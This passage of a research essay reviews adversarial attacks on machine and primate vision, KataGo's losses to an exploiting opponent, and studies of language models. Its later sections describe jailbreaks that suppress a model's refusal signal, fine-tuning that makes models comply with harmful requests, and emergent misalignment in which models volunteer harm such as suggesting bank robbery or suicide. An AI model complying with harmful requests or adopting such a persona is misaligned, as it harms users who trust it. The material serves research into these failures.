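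In one experiment, people saw two versions of a cat picture and were asked which looked more like a cat. One version made networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident. Averaged over the four sizes, people chose the first version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. (This range and the others here are 95% confidence intervals.) The perturbations may simply have made the cat sharper or blurrier, which would affect how much it looked like a cat.

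Another experiment used pictures of something else, perturbed towards "cat". The comparison picture carried the same perturbation flipped from left to right, so the amount of disturbance cannot explain the bias of 5 to 7 points. But one perturbation might be easier to see than the other once added to a picture, and people might pick the more distorted version whatever the question. A separate check found that the pictures perturbed towards the target did look more distorted, but that this did not account for people's choices.

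The omelette experiment, which Sohl-Dickstein summarised in his talk, controls for distortion more neatly. The researchers showed people two versions of a picture, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they asked which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who preferred the more distorted picture would give the same answer to both questions, so the preference would cancel out across the two kinds of block. The bias was again 5 to 7 points. However, the question is close to nonsense, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

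In all three experiments the bias grew with the size of the perturbation. It was still present at size 2, the smallest, where people in the omelette experiment chose the version that matched the question 52% of the time. Since the average over all four sizes was 5 to 7 points above chance, the three larger sizes must have averaged roughly 6 to 9 points above chance. The bias also varied by target category, but every category in every experiment showed some.

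The simulated retina turned out not to be essential, though Elsayed and colleagues had suspected it was important. The kind of network made some difference. When the researchers showed perturbations from the two main designs side by side, people preferred those built on self-attention networks (the design behind vision transformers) to those built on convolutional networks about 60% of the time. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, which may be why people responded to them.

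The 2018 study's seven authors all worked on the 2023 study too, so the later study is a new test of the idea but not an independent one.

### A small bias in a forced choice

If 100 people look at the two omelettes at size 2 and say which looks more like a cat, about 52 choose the version that networks classify as a cat and 48 choose the other. The perturbation might decide the answer for 4 people while the other 96 guess and split evenly, 48 to 48. Or it could make all 100 people very slightly more likely to choose that version. The percentages fit both explanations, but under either one, nobody believes that the omelette is a cat.

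People could not answer "neither", though nearly all of them presumably would have. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary. In the 2023 study, people who simply had to name what was in a single perturbed picture made relatively few mistakes, even at a perturbation size of 16. Their percepts were right, so telling them what the pictures showed could not have corrected their choices.

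The same kind of attack affected a network much more than it affected people. In the two-way test at size 2, a network that had played no part in building the perturbations chose the matching picture 85.3% of the time, about 35 points above chance, while people chose it 52% of the time, 2 points above chance. Careless clicking explains little of the gap, because even if people had answered a fifth of the questions at random, their bias on the rest would be only 2.5 points.

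The small bias is still informative because forced choices can reveal signals too weak for people to notice or report. Random noise would leave people at 50%, but they leaned the same way as the networks. Across individual pictures, the human bias also rose slightly with the bias of a network the attackers had not used (correlations of 0.13 to 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match). So human vision registers some of the faint patterns that networks rely on. Elsayed and Mozer describe this as brain activity giving "a hint of cat" to someone who sees a vase of flowers.

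Sohl-Dickstein showed one pair to the audience of his 2023 talk and counted about 50% more hands for the picture perturbed towards "cat", roughly a 60–40 split. The effect was much bigger than in the controlled experiments at the same size, but it came from a single pair, and people in the audience could see one another's hands.

The 2023 team worries about practical effects on large groups. Among a million people choosing between two near-identical pictures, a shift of 2 percentage points would change about 20,000 choices. Few choices in ordinary life are as evenly balanced as one between two pictures of omelettes. Both teams mention that a politician's photograph could be altered to make the face look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this.

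### When the picture itself has changed

Elsayed and colleagues assume that small perturbations don't change the true object in an image. That assumption is safe if people identify the object correctly when they have time, but shaky if they get it wrong even with unlimited time.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained the best network they could for CIFAR-10. An attack that could change each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale still fooled it on about 26% of the test pictures. In a small study, they asked people to label the pictures that had fooled the network, and estimated that people would label about 90% of all the attacked pictures correctly. If people made no mistakes on the pictures that did not fool the network, roughly four in ten of the pictures that fooled it also misled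 people.

That looks like the strongest evidence so far that people can be fooled, and it doesn't depend on a time limit. But Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures invalid, because the perturbation has changed them so much that their original labels no longer fit. One example is a picture labeled "horse" that people no longer call a horse. The network and the people may both be describing the new picture correctly, in which case the benchmark is wrong to still label it "horse".

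Both descriptions are defensible. The original photo was of a horse, so anyone who says "dog" is wrong about what was photographed. But if the altered picture looks like a dog to everyone who examines it carefully, it is a stretch to say they were all fooled. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time to look would need a better standard of truth than human labels.

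If people score about 90% on this benchmark, the best networks, at around 75%, are only about 15 points behind them. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that networks too would level off near 90%, and that matching people through scale alone, with current methods, would take an impractical amount of computing. Their results also suggest that adversarial training makes a network's mistakes more like ours. They cite earlier work by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who found that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacker uses a robust network to build them.

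### Guessing the machine's label

Other research tests whether people can predict how a machine will label an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants in all. In seven of them, the researchers told participants that a machine labels images, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its label. Many of the images were abstract patterns, such as a golden blob that a network had labelled "bagel" with high confidence.

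When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose between the machine's label for an image and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. In a harder version with all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. When the researchers didn't mention the machine and just asked "What is this?", 90% did. They concluded that human intuition is a better guide to machine mistakes than most people had assumed.

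A year later, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalyzed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and objected to how Zhou and Firestone had scored it. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the machine once, on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who matched it exactly once. By that method, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The participants matched the machine on about 5 of the 48 images, and none of 335 people matched it on half or more.

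Both descriptions of the data are accurate. Five matches is about five times what guessing would give, so people were not just guessing. But they still disagreed with the machine on nine images out of ten.

Dujmović and colleagues tested what people were picking up by changing the wrong answers offered for ten of the images. A network had labelled one image, which contains a bright orange curve, a volcano. When the three alternatives were random, people could choose "volcano" because nothing else on the list was orange and curved. The researchers replaced those alternatives with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across the ten images, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The network had given its own labels more than 99% confidence, choosing from 1,000 labels that included the new alternatives.

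The researchers chose the rival labels by eye so that each shared some visible feature with the image, which made the test hard and low scores likely. The scores still show that people were matching colours and shapes rather than recognising objects. The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of labels. Dujmović and colleagues made new images resembling television static and found that people agreed with the machine's labels only at chance, whereas Zhou and Firestone's participants had done better than chance on all eight of their static images. Zhou and Firestone mention that a close look at their images reveals a small object, often near the centre.

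They also conjectured that an attack will tend to produce images that people find similar to the target if its noise is visible, it transfers widely, and it works against a system about as accurate as people. Dujmović and colleagues tested images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. People chose the machine's label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when they were close rivals. The conjecture holds only if "similar" means more similar than an obviously wrong alternative.

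Adversarial training has not settled how far images that fool machines also fool people. Reznik and colleagues found that their robust networks disagreed with one another about images on which people mostly agreed. When they also took account of how confident people and networks were, they found a weak match between people and the two convolutional networks. The study tested whether people and networks share categories, not whether perturbations fool people, because its images were not slightly altered photographs.

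However the dispute comes out, guessing a machine's label is different from being fooled by a picture. A participant who correctly guesses that the machine's label was "bagel" still knows that she is looking at a golden blob. Zhou and Firestone make the same point by comparing the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without seeming to be one. They say people can distinguish looking like something from being it, while a network has to pick whichever label fits best. Agreement between people and machines would therefore show whether people can see what misled the machine, but not whether they misjudged the picture themselves.

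### What is left of the premise

The 2018 experiment supports the premise that images built to fool networks also fool people, though under narrow conditions. The perturbation was visible, people saw each image for about a sixteenth of a second, and they made a few extra errors per hundred answers. This is enough for an argument that needs only one fooled person. The experiments with longer viewing don't add much support, because people leaned towards the attacker's label without mistaking what the picture showed. Whether the altered horse counts depends on whether the picture still shows a horse.

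The argument is weaker if it relies on people and networks being fooled in closely similar ways. Someone who mistakes a briefly flashed image of a cat for a dog can usually correct the mistake by looking again, whereas a trained image classifier given the same pixels again will normally produce the same wrong label with the same confidence. The person has barely been fooled, so it is no surprise that their goals are unharmed. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about what would happen to the goals of someone fooled as thoroughly as the network.

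These results can also support the worry that networks learn alien concepts. Human vision copes with perturbations that defeat networks, which suggests that a system can learn to recognise cats without acquiring this weakness, and that present networks have learned something different. That conclusion would be safe if people with time to look were robust to all adversarial images. If they are vulnerable to attacks that forward-only networks can't produce, the difference between human and machine vision may partly reflect how much access attackers have had to each.

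## What attacks on the primate visual system show

Images built on neural networks, like those in the 2018 experiment, can exploit only the weaknesses that people share with those networks. Researchers at MIT have since targeted the primate visual system more directly. They designed images to disrupt the responses of a monkey's neurons, refitting their model of those neurons every day, and they built images for people using networks that respond more like a primate brain. They found much larger effects, although some of their perturbations were not very small.

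### Attacks on a monkey's neurons

Primates identify objects using a series of visual areas that ends in the inferior temporal cortex. Neurons there respond to complicated things such as faces or hands, and the area is roughly equivalent to the layer of an image network just before the one that picks a label. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from 21 sites in this area of a monkey's brain, where an electrode at each site picked up the firing of nearby neurons.

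They defined a site's sensitivity as follows:

s(ε) = average over images x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

Here r(x) is the site's firing rate when the monkey sees image x, δ is the perturbation, and σ is the standard deviation of the site's firing rate across many unaltered images. Suppose σ is 20 spikes per second. If the worst perturbation within the limit moves the firing rate from 50 to 60, the sensitivity for that image is 10/20, or 0.5. Dividing by σ lets researchers compare neurons, whose firing is measured in spikes per second, with artificial units, whose outputs have no natural scale.

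An attacker cannot compute gradients through real neurons, so Guo and colleagues built a substitute model and improved it over six days. They started with an adversarially trained network and connected it to the 21 sites with random weights. For each site and photograph, they calculated the perturbation that the model predicted would most raise or lower the site's firing. The monkey then viewed the original and perturbed photographs in random order for about five hours. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey. The researchers then retrained the model on the recorded firing, including the responses to the attacks, and repeated the process the next day with new photographs.

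The attacks became more effective as the data accumulated. For the smallest perturbations, the change in firing grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Random noise of the same size, or blending in a little of another photograph, changed the neurons' firing much less.

On the final day, the monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The first result fits the usual belief that primate vision is far more robust than machine vision, but the second does not.

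The perturbations could also override a site's usual preference for some image categories over others. One site, for example, responded strongly to some categories and weakly to others, including dogs. On average, a perturbation slightly larger than 2.5 (measured as Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1) was enough to make a site respond as strongly to its least preferred category as to its most preferred. With perturbations of size 10, the sites fired at about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. The altered pictures usually did not look like images from those preferred categories.

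The monkey's measured sensitivity is a lower bound. The researchers attacked the networks with exact gradients and kept the best of 100 attempts, but they attacked the neurons through an imperfect model, and a better model could only have found larger effects. To avoid mistaking random variation in firing for an effect, they counted a change in the attack's favour only if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and they subtracted changes in the other direction.

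One commenter extended this study from the concept "dog" to the concept "good", but the monkey only had to look at a dot, so the study does not show that it misjudged anything. Recognition presumably draws on many neurons at once, and Guo and colleagues designed each perturbation to change the response at one site. If a later brain area averaged 1,000 sites, shifting one site's response by its full normal spread would shift the average by only a thousandth of that amount, unless the other responses also shifted. The monkey also saw the images only briefly, and a longer look might have allowed other parts of the brain to correct the signal.

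Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that primate vision seems robust when its neurons are so easy to disturb. Either primates' object recognition is less robust than people think, or some unknown mechanism corrects the errors, in the inferior temporal cortex or beyond it. Their test with people shows that image changes large enough to alter a monkey's neural firing can be barely noticeable to humans. Fifty online participants saw two images in quick succession and had to say whether they were identical. With a perturbation of size 1, which was enough to change the monkey's firing, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

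### Changing what people report

Two members of the same team tested human judgements directly the following year. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used images designed with adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, an artificial neural network (ANN). The paper was published as *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Each of the 119 online participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds with no mask, then chose among nine labels, such as "dog", "frog" and "insect", with no time limit.

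When the researchers built the perturbations using a standard network, people almost always chose the original category. When they used a network trained to resist perturbations of size 3, and made the perturbations size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers picked a wrong category in advance as the target, about 60% of answers matched it, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, had no such effect.

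People could still choose the original label, so when most of them called a picture of a dog something else, the picture had lost much of what made it look like a dog. In the omelette experiment, by contrast, neither answer was true and people could not say so. In the study that offered the original label, longer viewing did not undo the effect. At size 20, people made about as many errors with 800 milliseconds as with 200, according to its supplement. The effects of the flashed cats and dogs in 2018, however, had seemed to depend on people having little time.

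The starting picture mattered little. People gave the researchers' chosen answer 51–55% of the time when the starting pictures were photographs collected separately from the usual test set, and 70% of the time when they were pure static. But static often failed to turn into a convincing animal, and people had to pick one of the nine labels anyway.

People were still harder to fool than machines. For a fair comparison, the researchers tested the images on a second network of the same type, trained from a different random start and not used in the attack. People typically needed perturbations about twice as large to make as many mistakes as that network did. This probably overstates the human advantage. The two networks had the same design and training, so the one that guided the attack was a much better guide to the other's weaknesses than to those of anyone's brain.

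### How small these changes were

Comparing these sizes with those of the earlier human experiments requires a conversion. The researchers who flashed images of animals and omelettes limited the change to any single pixel value, whereas the MIT group limited the Euclidean distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. If every value changes by the full limit, the Euclidean distance is the limit times the square root of 150,528, or about 388. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the 2018 limit of 32/255 gives a distance of 48.7, the figure that Guo and colleagues report.

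The conversion isn't exact in the other direction, because a Euclidean limit fixes the typical change per value (the root-mean-square) but not the largest change. The table treats every image as 224 by 224 pixels.

| Experiment | Euclidean size, 0–1 scale | Typical change per value, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, smallest | 1 | 0.7 |
| Guo and colleagues, largest reported here | 10 | 6.6 |
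| Omelettes and similar pictures, smallest | up to 3.0 | up to 2 |
| Omelettes and similar pictures, largest | up to 24.3 | up to 16 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | 30 | 19.7 |
| Flashed cats and dogs | up to 48.7 | up to 32 |

The monkey's neurons therefore responded to much smaller changes than the ones that altered people's answers. Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as their main limit because random noise of that size barely affects people, who misnamed 13.4% of noisy pictures and 11.6% of clean ones. But 30 is almost a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs, about 132.

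Guo and colleagues had dismissed larger budgets in 2022, citing Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who showed that anyone with a Euclidean budget above 20 can fool people by pasting a new object into the picture, without a model of the brain. That makes the 2023 result at size 30 less surprising. But the networks also made the original animal mostly disappear, which blending failed to do, by spreading the change efficiently through the picture.

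This raises the same difficulty as the altered horse that people no longer call a horse. If people see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, for example, either the picture now shows a bird and they are reading it correctly, or they have been thoroughly fooled. The 2023 study is the best evidence that a machine can control what people see, but it doesn't show which description is right.

### Why the attacker's network matters

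Standard networks are poor guides to the brain even when they predict its activity well. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted many networks to brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. The networks were about equally good at predicting activity in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. But a change to an image too small for people to notice could push a standard network's prediction for the face area far outside its normal range, and the same change usually did not affect other networks' predictions.

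Perturbations built on adversarially trained networks transferred much better. This part of the study was entirely computational, and nobody viewed the altered pictures in a scanner. Tests on monkeys support the same conclusion. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* reports that a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one predicted the firing of inferior temporal neurons almost equally well, but differed greatly in how well researchers could use them to control it. Images generated with the adversarially trained network changed the firing by the intended amounts.

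An attack may therefore fail on people because the attacker designed the images with an unsuitable network. The 2018 study used ten networks without adversarial training, so its images probably understated how far people can be misled. How much an even better network would strengthen these attacks is unknown.

### Steering groups of neurons

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) then tested whether images could impose a chosen pattern of activity on several sites at once. In six experiments on three macaques, they recorded responses to about 10,000 photographs on the first day. Overnight they fitted an adversarially trained network to about ten sites and used it to alter new photographs, which they showed the monkeys the next day.

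The aim was to shift the group's activity in a chosen direction without changing it in others. In the simplest case, this meant raising one site's activity without affecting its neighbours. One site fired 54 to 294 times per second across the unaltered photographs and averaged 514 for the altered versions. In the more general tests, the typical shift in the chosen direction was 2.7 standard deviations, where a site's normal range spans about four. There were also unwanted changes in other directions, less than half as large.

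In a demonstration, the researchers divided the letters "MIT" into 11 columns and designed images to produce each column as a pattern of neural activity. To imitate natural viewing, they showed the monkeys sequences of eight views of a scene, each for about 180 milliseconds. Averaged over the scenes, the recorded activity formed recognisable letters.

Such images would be hard to use outside a laboratory. The fitted network predicted that no single overlay would work on every picture, so an attacker would need to compute a new perturbation for each view before the eyes reached it. The network also predicted larger effects than the researchers recorded, and they suggest that each animal may have quirks that a general model misses. They worked with about ten sites in an area of roughly 10 million neurons, and they leave open whether the method scales up.

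The perturbations looked nearly invisible to the researchers, but they did not test whether the monkeys' perception changed. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to much the same experience. That could help explain the paradox in the 2022 results, because neural activity could change a lot while perception stayed the same.

The monkey experiments also suggest a kind of attack that the human counterexample leaves out. The inferior temporal cortex sends signals to the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning. The researchers speculate that subtle images might one day alter activity in these areas, for medical benefit, with little effect on what a person sees. If that worked, a person could see a picture correctly while something closer to motivation changed, and telling them what the picture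 showed would not reverse the change. This is only an idea so far, and the experiments did not measure what the monkeys wanted.

### Images that only a machine would call a cat

In the work described so far, adversarially trained networks become more like primate vision. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a March 2026 paper by Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, seems to point the other way. It concerns the set of all images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and how many independent ways an image can vary within that set.

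To count these, the researchers started from random static and followed the gradient until the network was confident. They repeated this many times and measured how the resulting images varied:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one independent direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the formula gives 10²/10 = 10. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, it gives a number close to 1.

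Each small colour photograph in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers. The set of images a standard network assigned to a class had a dimension of about 3,060, so the images it classed as "cat" spread in almost every possible direction. Real photographs of a class had a dimension of about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the most robust stayed at around 250. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the dimension. If each direction allowed only two distinguishable settings, 10 directions would give 1,024 combinations, and 250 would give a number with 76 digits.

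The researchers use this to explain why attacks succeed. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change can always turn a photograph of a dog into an image that the network calls a cat. In a simplified calculation, the expected squared distance from a random image to a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's number of dimensions rises from very few to all 3,072.

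Most of the images that the networks confidently labelled still looked like static to people. The exceptions were a few images from the most robust networks, in the classes with the lowest dimensions, that looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

The evidence for the human side of this comparison is weaker than for the machine side. The figure of 10 describes photographs that people took, and nobody asked people which of all possible images they would call a cat. They would surely also accept drawings, cartoons and odd distortions, so the true human figure is probably higher. The network's images came from a search that starts in static, and no one can run that search on a person. Still, it is implausible that people would confidently see cats in most of the static that fools a standard network.

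### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies mostly measure different things. Gaziv and colleagues started from recognisable photographs, limited how much they could be changed, and asked people what they saw. The 2026 researchers started from static, set no limit on the changes, and tested only networks. A network may predict human vision well for images close to real photographs and very badly for images far from them.

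Adversarial training would produce this pattern. As Reznik and colleagues point out, it directly corrects a network's answers only within a fixed distance of natural images, and the generated pictures in their experiment lay beyond that distance. Among the 17 robust networks not used to make the pictures, those that did better on the standard robustness test were no closer to people's judgements. Smaller sets of images therefore need not have the same boundaries as human categories.

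The 2026 paper's claim that the perturbations that fool neural networks do not fool people does conflict with the human data. The claim is roughly true of perturbations built on standard networks, which barely affected people in the 2023 experiment, but perturbations built on adversarially trained networks do fool people, at least when they are about ten times as large as the ones the network had learned to resist.

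Researchers have attacked artificial networks directly, but they have tested people only with images made by attacking similar systems. When Reznik and colleagues attacked robust networks directly, the networks matched people's answers only about half the time, compared with 65–72% of the time on pictures designed to make other networks disagree. Direct attacks thus expose errors that attacks on similar systems miss. Individual people may have weak points of their own that have stayed hidden because targeting one person is so difficult. In 2022, Guo and colleagues proposed looking for them by repeating their daily cycle of attacking and refitting, with a person's answers in place of a monkey's neurons. The 2023 study did not do this, since it never refitted its networks to anyone's responses.

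## Whether mistakes and motives are separate inside AI systems

The human counterexample is relevant to AI only if an AI system can also misread its input and keep its goal. Researchers can't examine a person's brain in enough detail to check this. They can read every number inside a neural network, change some of them and see how it behaves, so they can partly test the question in AI systems. The clearest case is a program whose goal nobody disputes.

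### KataGo's losses

KataGo, the Go program that lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it, learned mostly by playing against itself. For any board, its network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of its own chance of winning. Training pushes that estimate towards the actual results of games. A search procedure uses both outputs to explore lines of play before choosing a move. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", and KataGo plays better with more visits.

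In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat the Go AI KataGo. The opponent places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The opponent is otherwise so bad at Go that amateurs beat it.

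For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A mistaken perception of the board should produce this pattern. If KataGo had been trying to lose, an accurate estimate would have fallen steadily as the plan worked.

The correction test is awkward to run here, because nobody can tell KataGo that the ring is in danger. The nearest substitute is more search, which lets the program examine where its moves lead. Raising the search from 4,096 visits per move to 10 million cut the opponent's win rate from 97% to 72%. The correction is only partial, because the search uses the same faulty estimates to decide which lines to explore. But KataGo's estimate does change once the capture is obvious, which suggests that the program was missing information rather than disregarding it.

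KataGo is more like the driver who mistook a pedestrian for a shadow than the agent that prints counterfeit money. A sceptic could object that KataGo's search tries to maximise its network's estimate of winning, so its real goal would be to reach positions that the network rates as won, which it does until the last few moves. But that high rating disappears when the result becomes clear, whereas the counterfeiter stays content with notes it knows to be fake.

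### Defences that moved the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions containing the ring. The original opponent soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a later KataGo network that used just 32 visits per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

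Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that the program met a series of new opponents. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. The table gives the best-known results at high levels of search, but those levels differ, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

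| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games lost to a new or retrained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

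The defences did make attacks harder. One new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the nine-round program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another opponent used a different trick against the December 2023 version. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating a board stopped KataGo from taking them back. KataGo's network receives a marker for moves that this rule forbids, so its input already contained some of the information it needed.

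A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo nearly has the right concept of a group in danger, with one or two bugs, or has so many faults that a new opponent will always find another. The second answer fits the results better so far. The rings that beat the nine-round program look almost the same to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against, but what the network learned from one did not transfer smoothly to the next. The 2024 tests appear to be the latest published, so nobody has shown whether much more training would fix these weaknesses.

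KataGo's errors are separate from its goal because the rules of Go determine who won, regardless of the network's estimate. If the developers had instead rewarded a program for keeping its groups safe, and let its own network judge which groups were safe, the same fault would be part of the goal. The program would then lose its ring-shaped groups while fully meeting its target. Language models are closer to this second case because no rulebook defines a good answer.

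### Recognising harm and refusing to help

Developers train chatbots on examples of good answers and on ratings, and hope that the models learn what the developers intended, such as refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak might work by making the model mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the model might detect the harm and help anyway.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the difference inside three small open models. At each layer of its network, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers took the hidden states at the end of many requests and computed

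harm direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

They then computed a refusal direction in the same way, from requests the model refused and requests it accepted. For this they used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, after the fixed formatting that follows the user's words. Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusals alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

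To separate recognising harm from refusing, the researchers asked the model a question for which the two call for opposite answers. They asked whether a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request dangerous. Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No".

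Some kinds of jailbreak lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal often stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm signal too, so the model seemed to classify the request as harmless. When the researchers trained a model on 50 to 400 examples of answering harmful requests, it began to accept new harmful requests, but its harm signal hardly changed.

It is less clear how often a model complies with a request that it has internally marked as harmful. Among the harmful requests that the models accepted, the harm signal classified 94% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. For persuasively reworded requests, the figures were 42% in Llama 2, 65% in Llama 3 and 75% in Qwen2. These figures depend on a cut-off that the researchers left at zero and did not tune. Taken at face value, they mean that the models misjudged a good share of the harmful requests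 they accepted.

Later work mostly supports a separation. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), three models complied with more than 96% of harmful coding requests after each was trained on 300 harmful examples. Yet a simple classifier reading their hidden states still scored a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time. *HARC* (2026) reports that how far the harm and refusal directions differ depends on the layer, and that this pattern recurs in five families of models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, in much the same way for every language, while refusal takes shape in late layers and is uneven across languages.

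That last study also found that the internal change accompanying a refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction. Refusal could still depend on harm, just as a thermostat switches a current according to the temperature, which is a different quantity. Late layers may use the harm signal to produce a refusal that is represented in a different direction.

This kind of separation both supports and weakens the human counterexample. The counterexample covers only misreadings, which persuasive rewording seems to produce in some cases. When the harm signal stays high and the model helps anyway, telling it that the request is harmful adds nothing. The model is then more like the second driver, who saw the pedestrian and drove on. This doesn't necessarily show a bad motive, because the refusal may have been a trained habit attached to certain cues, with no wish to prevent harm behind it.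 In that case, an attack that removes the cues would show that the model lacks a good motive, not that it has a bad one.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose sample answers contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also caused it. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

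That model had not been tricked. The question was harmless and contained no false facts, so there was no misreading to correct. To show that the model's disposition had changed, researchers had to rule out the simpler explanation that the training had switched off its refusals. The OpenAI team had a version of GPT-4o that had learned to answer every request and had never learned to refuse. It scored 7% on their misalignment test and behaved badly in a few narrow areas, which included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It showed malice across the test questions only after it was trained on bad advice. Going along with harmful requests is therefore distinct from volunteering harm that nobody asked for.

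In a second control, Betley's team kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way still write insecure code about as often as the others but do not become malicious in general. So learning to write insecure code was not enough to make a model broadly malicious. The difference seems to come from what the code implied about its writer.

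*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on the teaching version, which served as the control, showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions but noticeable misalignment when the prompt had an educational framing like the one in training. Training had changed the models' disposition, but the standard questions lacked the framing that triggered it.

The OpenAI team also looked for the change inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into many simpler features, each active only some of the time. Of its 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose average activity rose most after the bad training and tested each by turning it up or down. Ten features controlled the misbehaviour best. The strongest responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature.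 Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. Its activity also rose when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the misalignment test still detected no misbehaviour.

Some researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, and that later training on bad advice strengthens the nasty ones because they are more likely to give such advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced features linked to such characters in four open models back to web documents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

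The toxic persona feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. In the controls, tricked models and changed models behave in clearly different ways, but the distinction is less clear internally because both can involve the same feature. A prompt increases its activation for one conversation, while training increases it for all of them.

Several of the other features concern sarcasm and satire, and some of the misaligned models did give absurd or satirical answers. One could argue that these models misread the situation and wrote parody where the user wanted help, which would make emergent misalignment partly a fault of perception after all. But the correction test counts against treating it as harmless, since the user's question already makes the situation clear.

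### How solid the effect is

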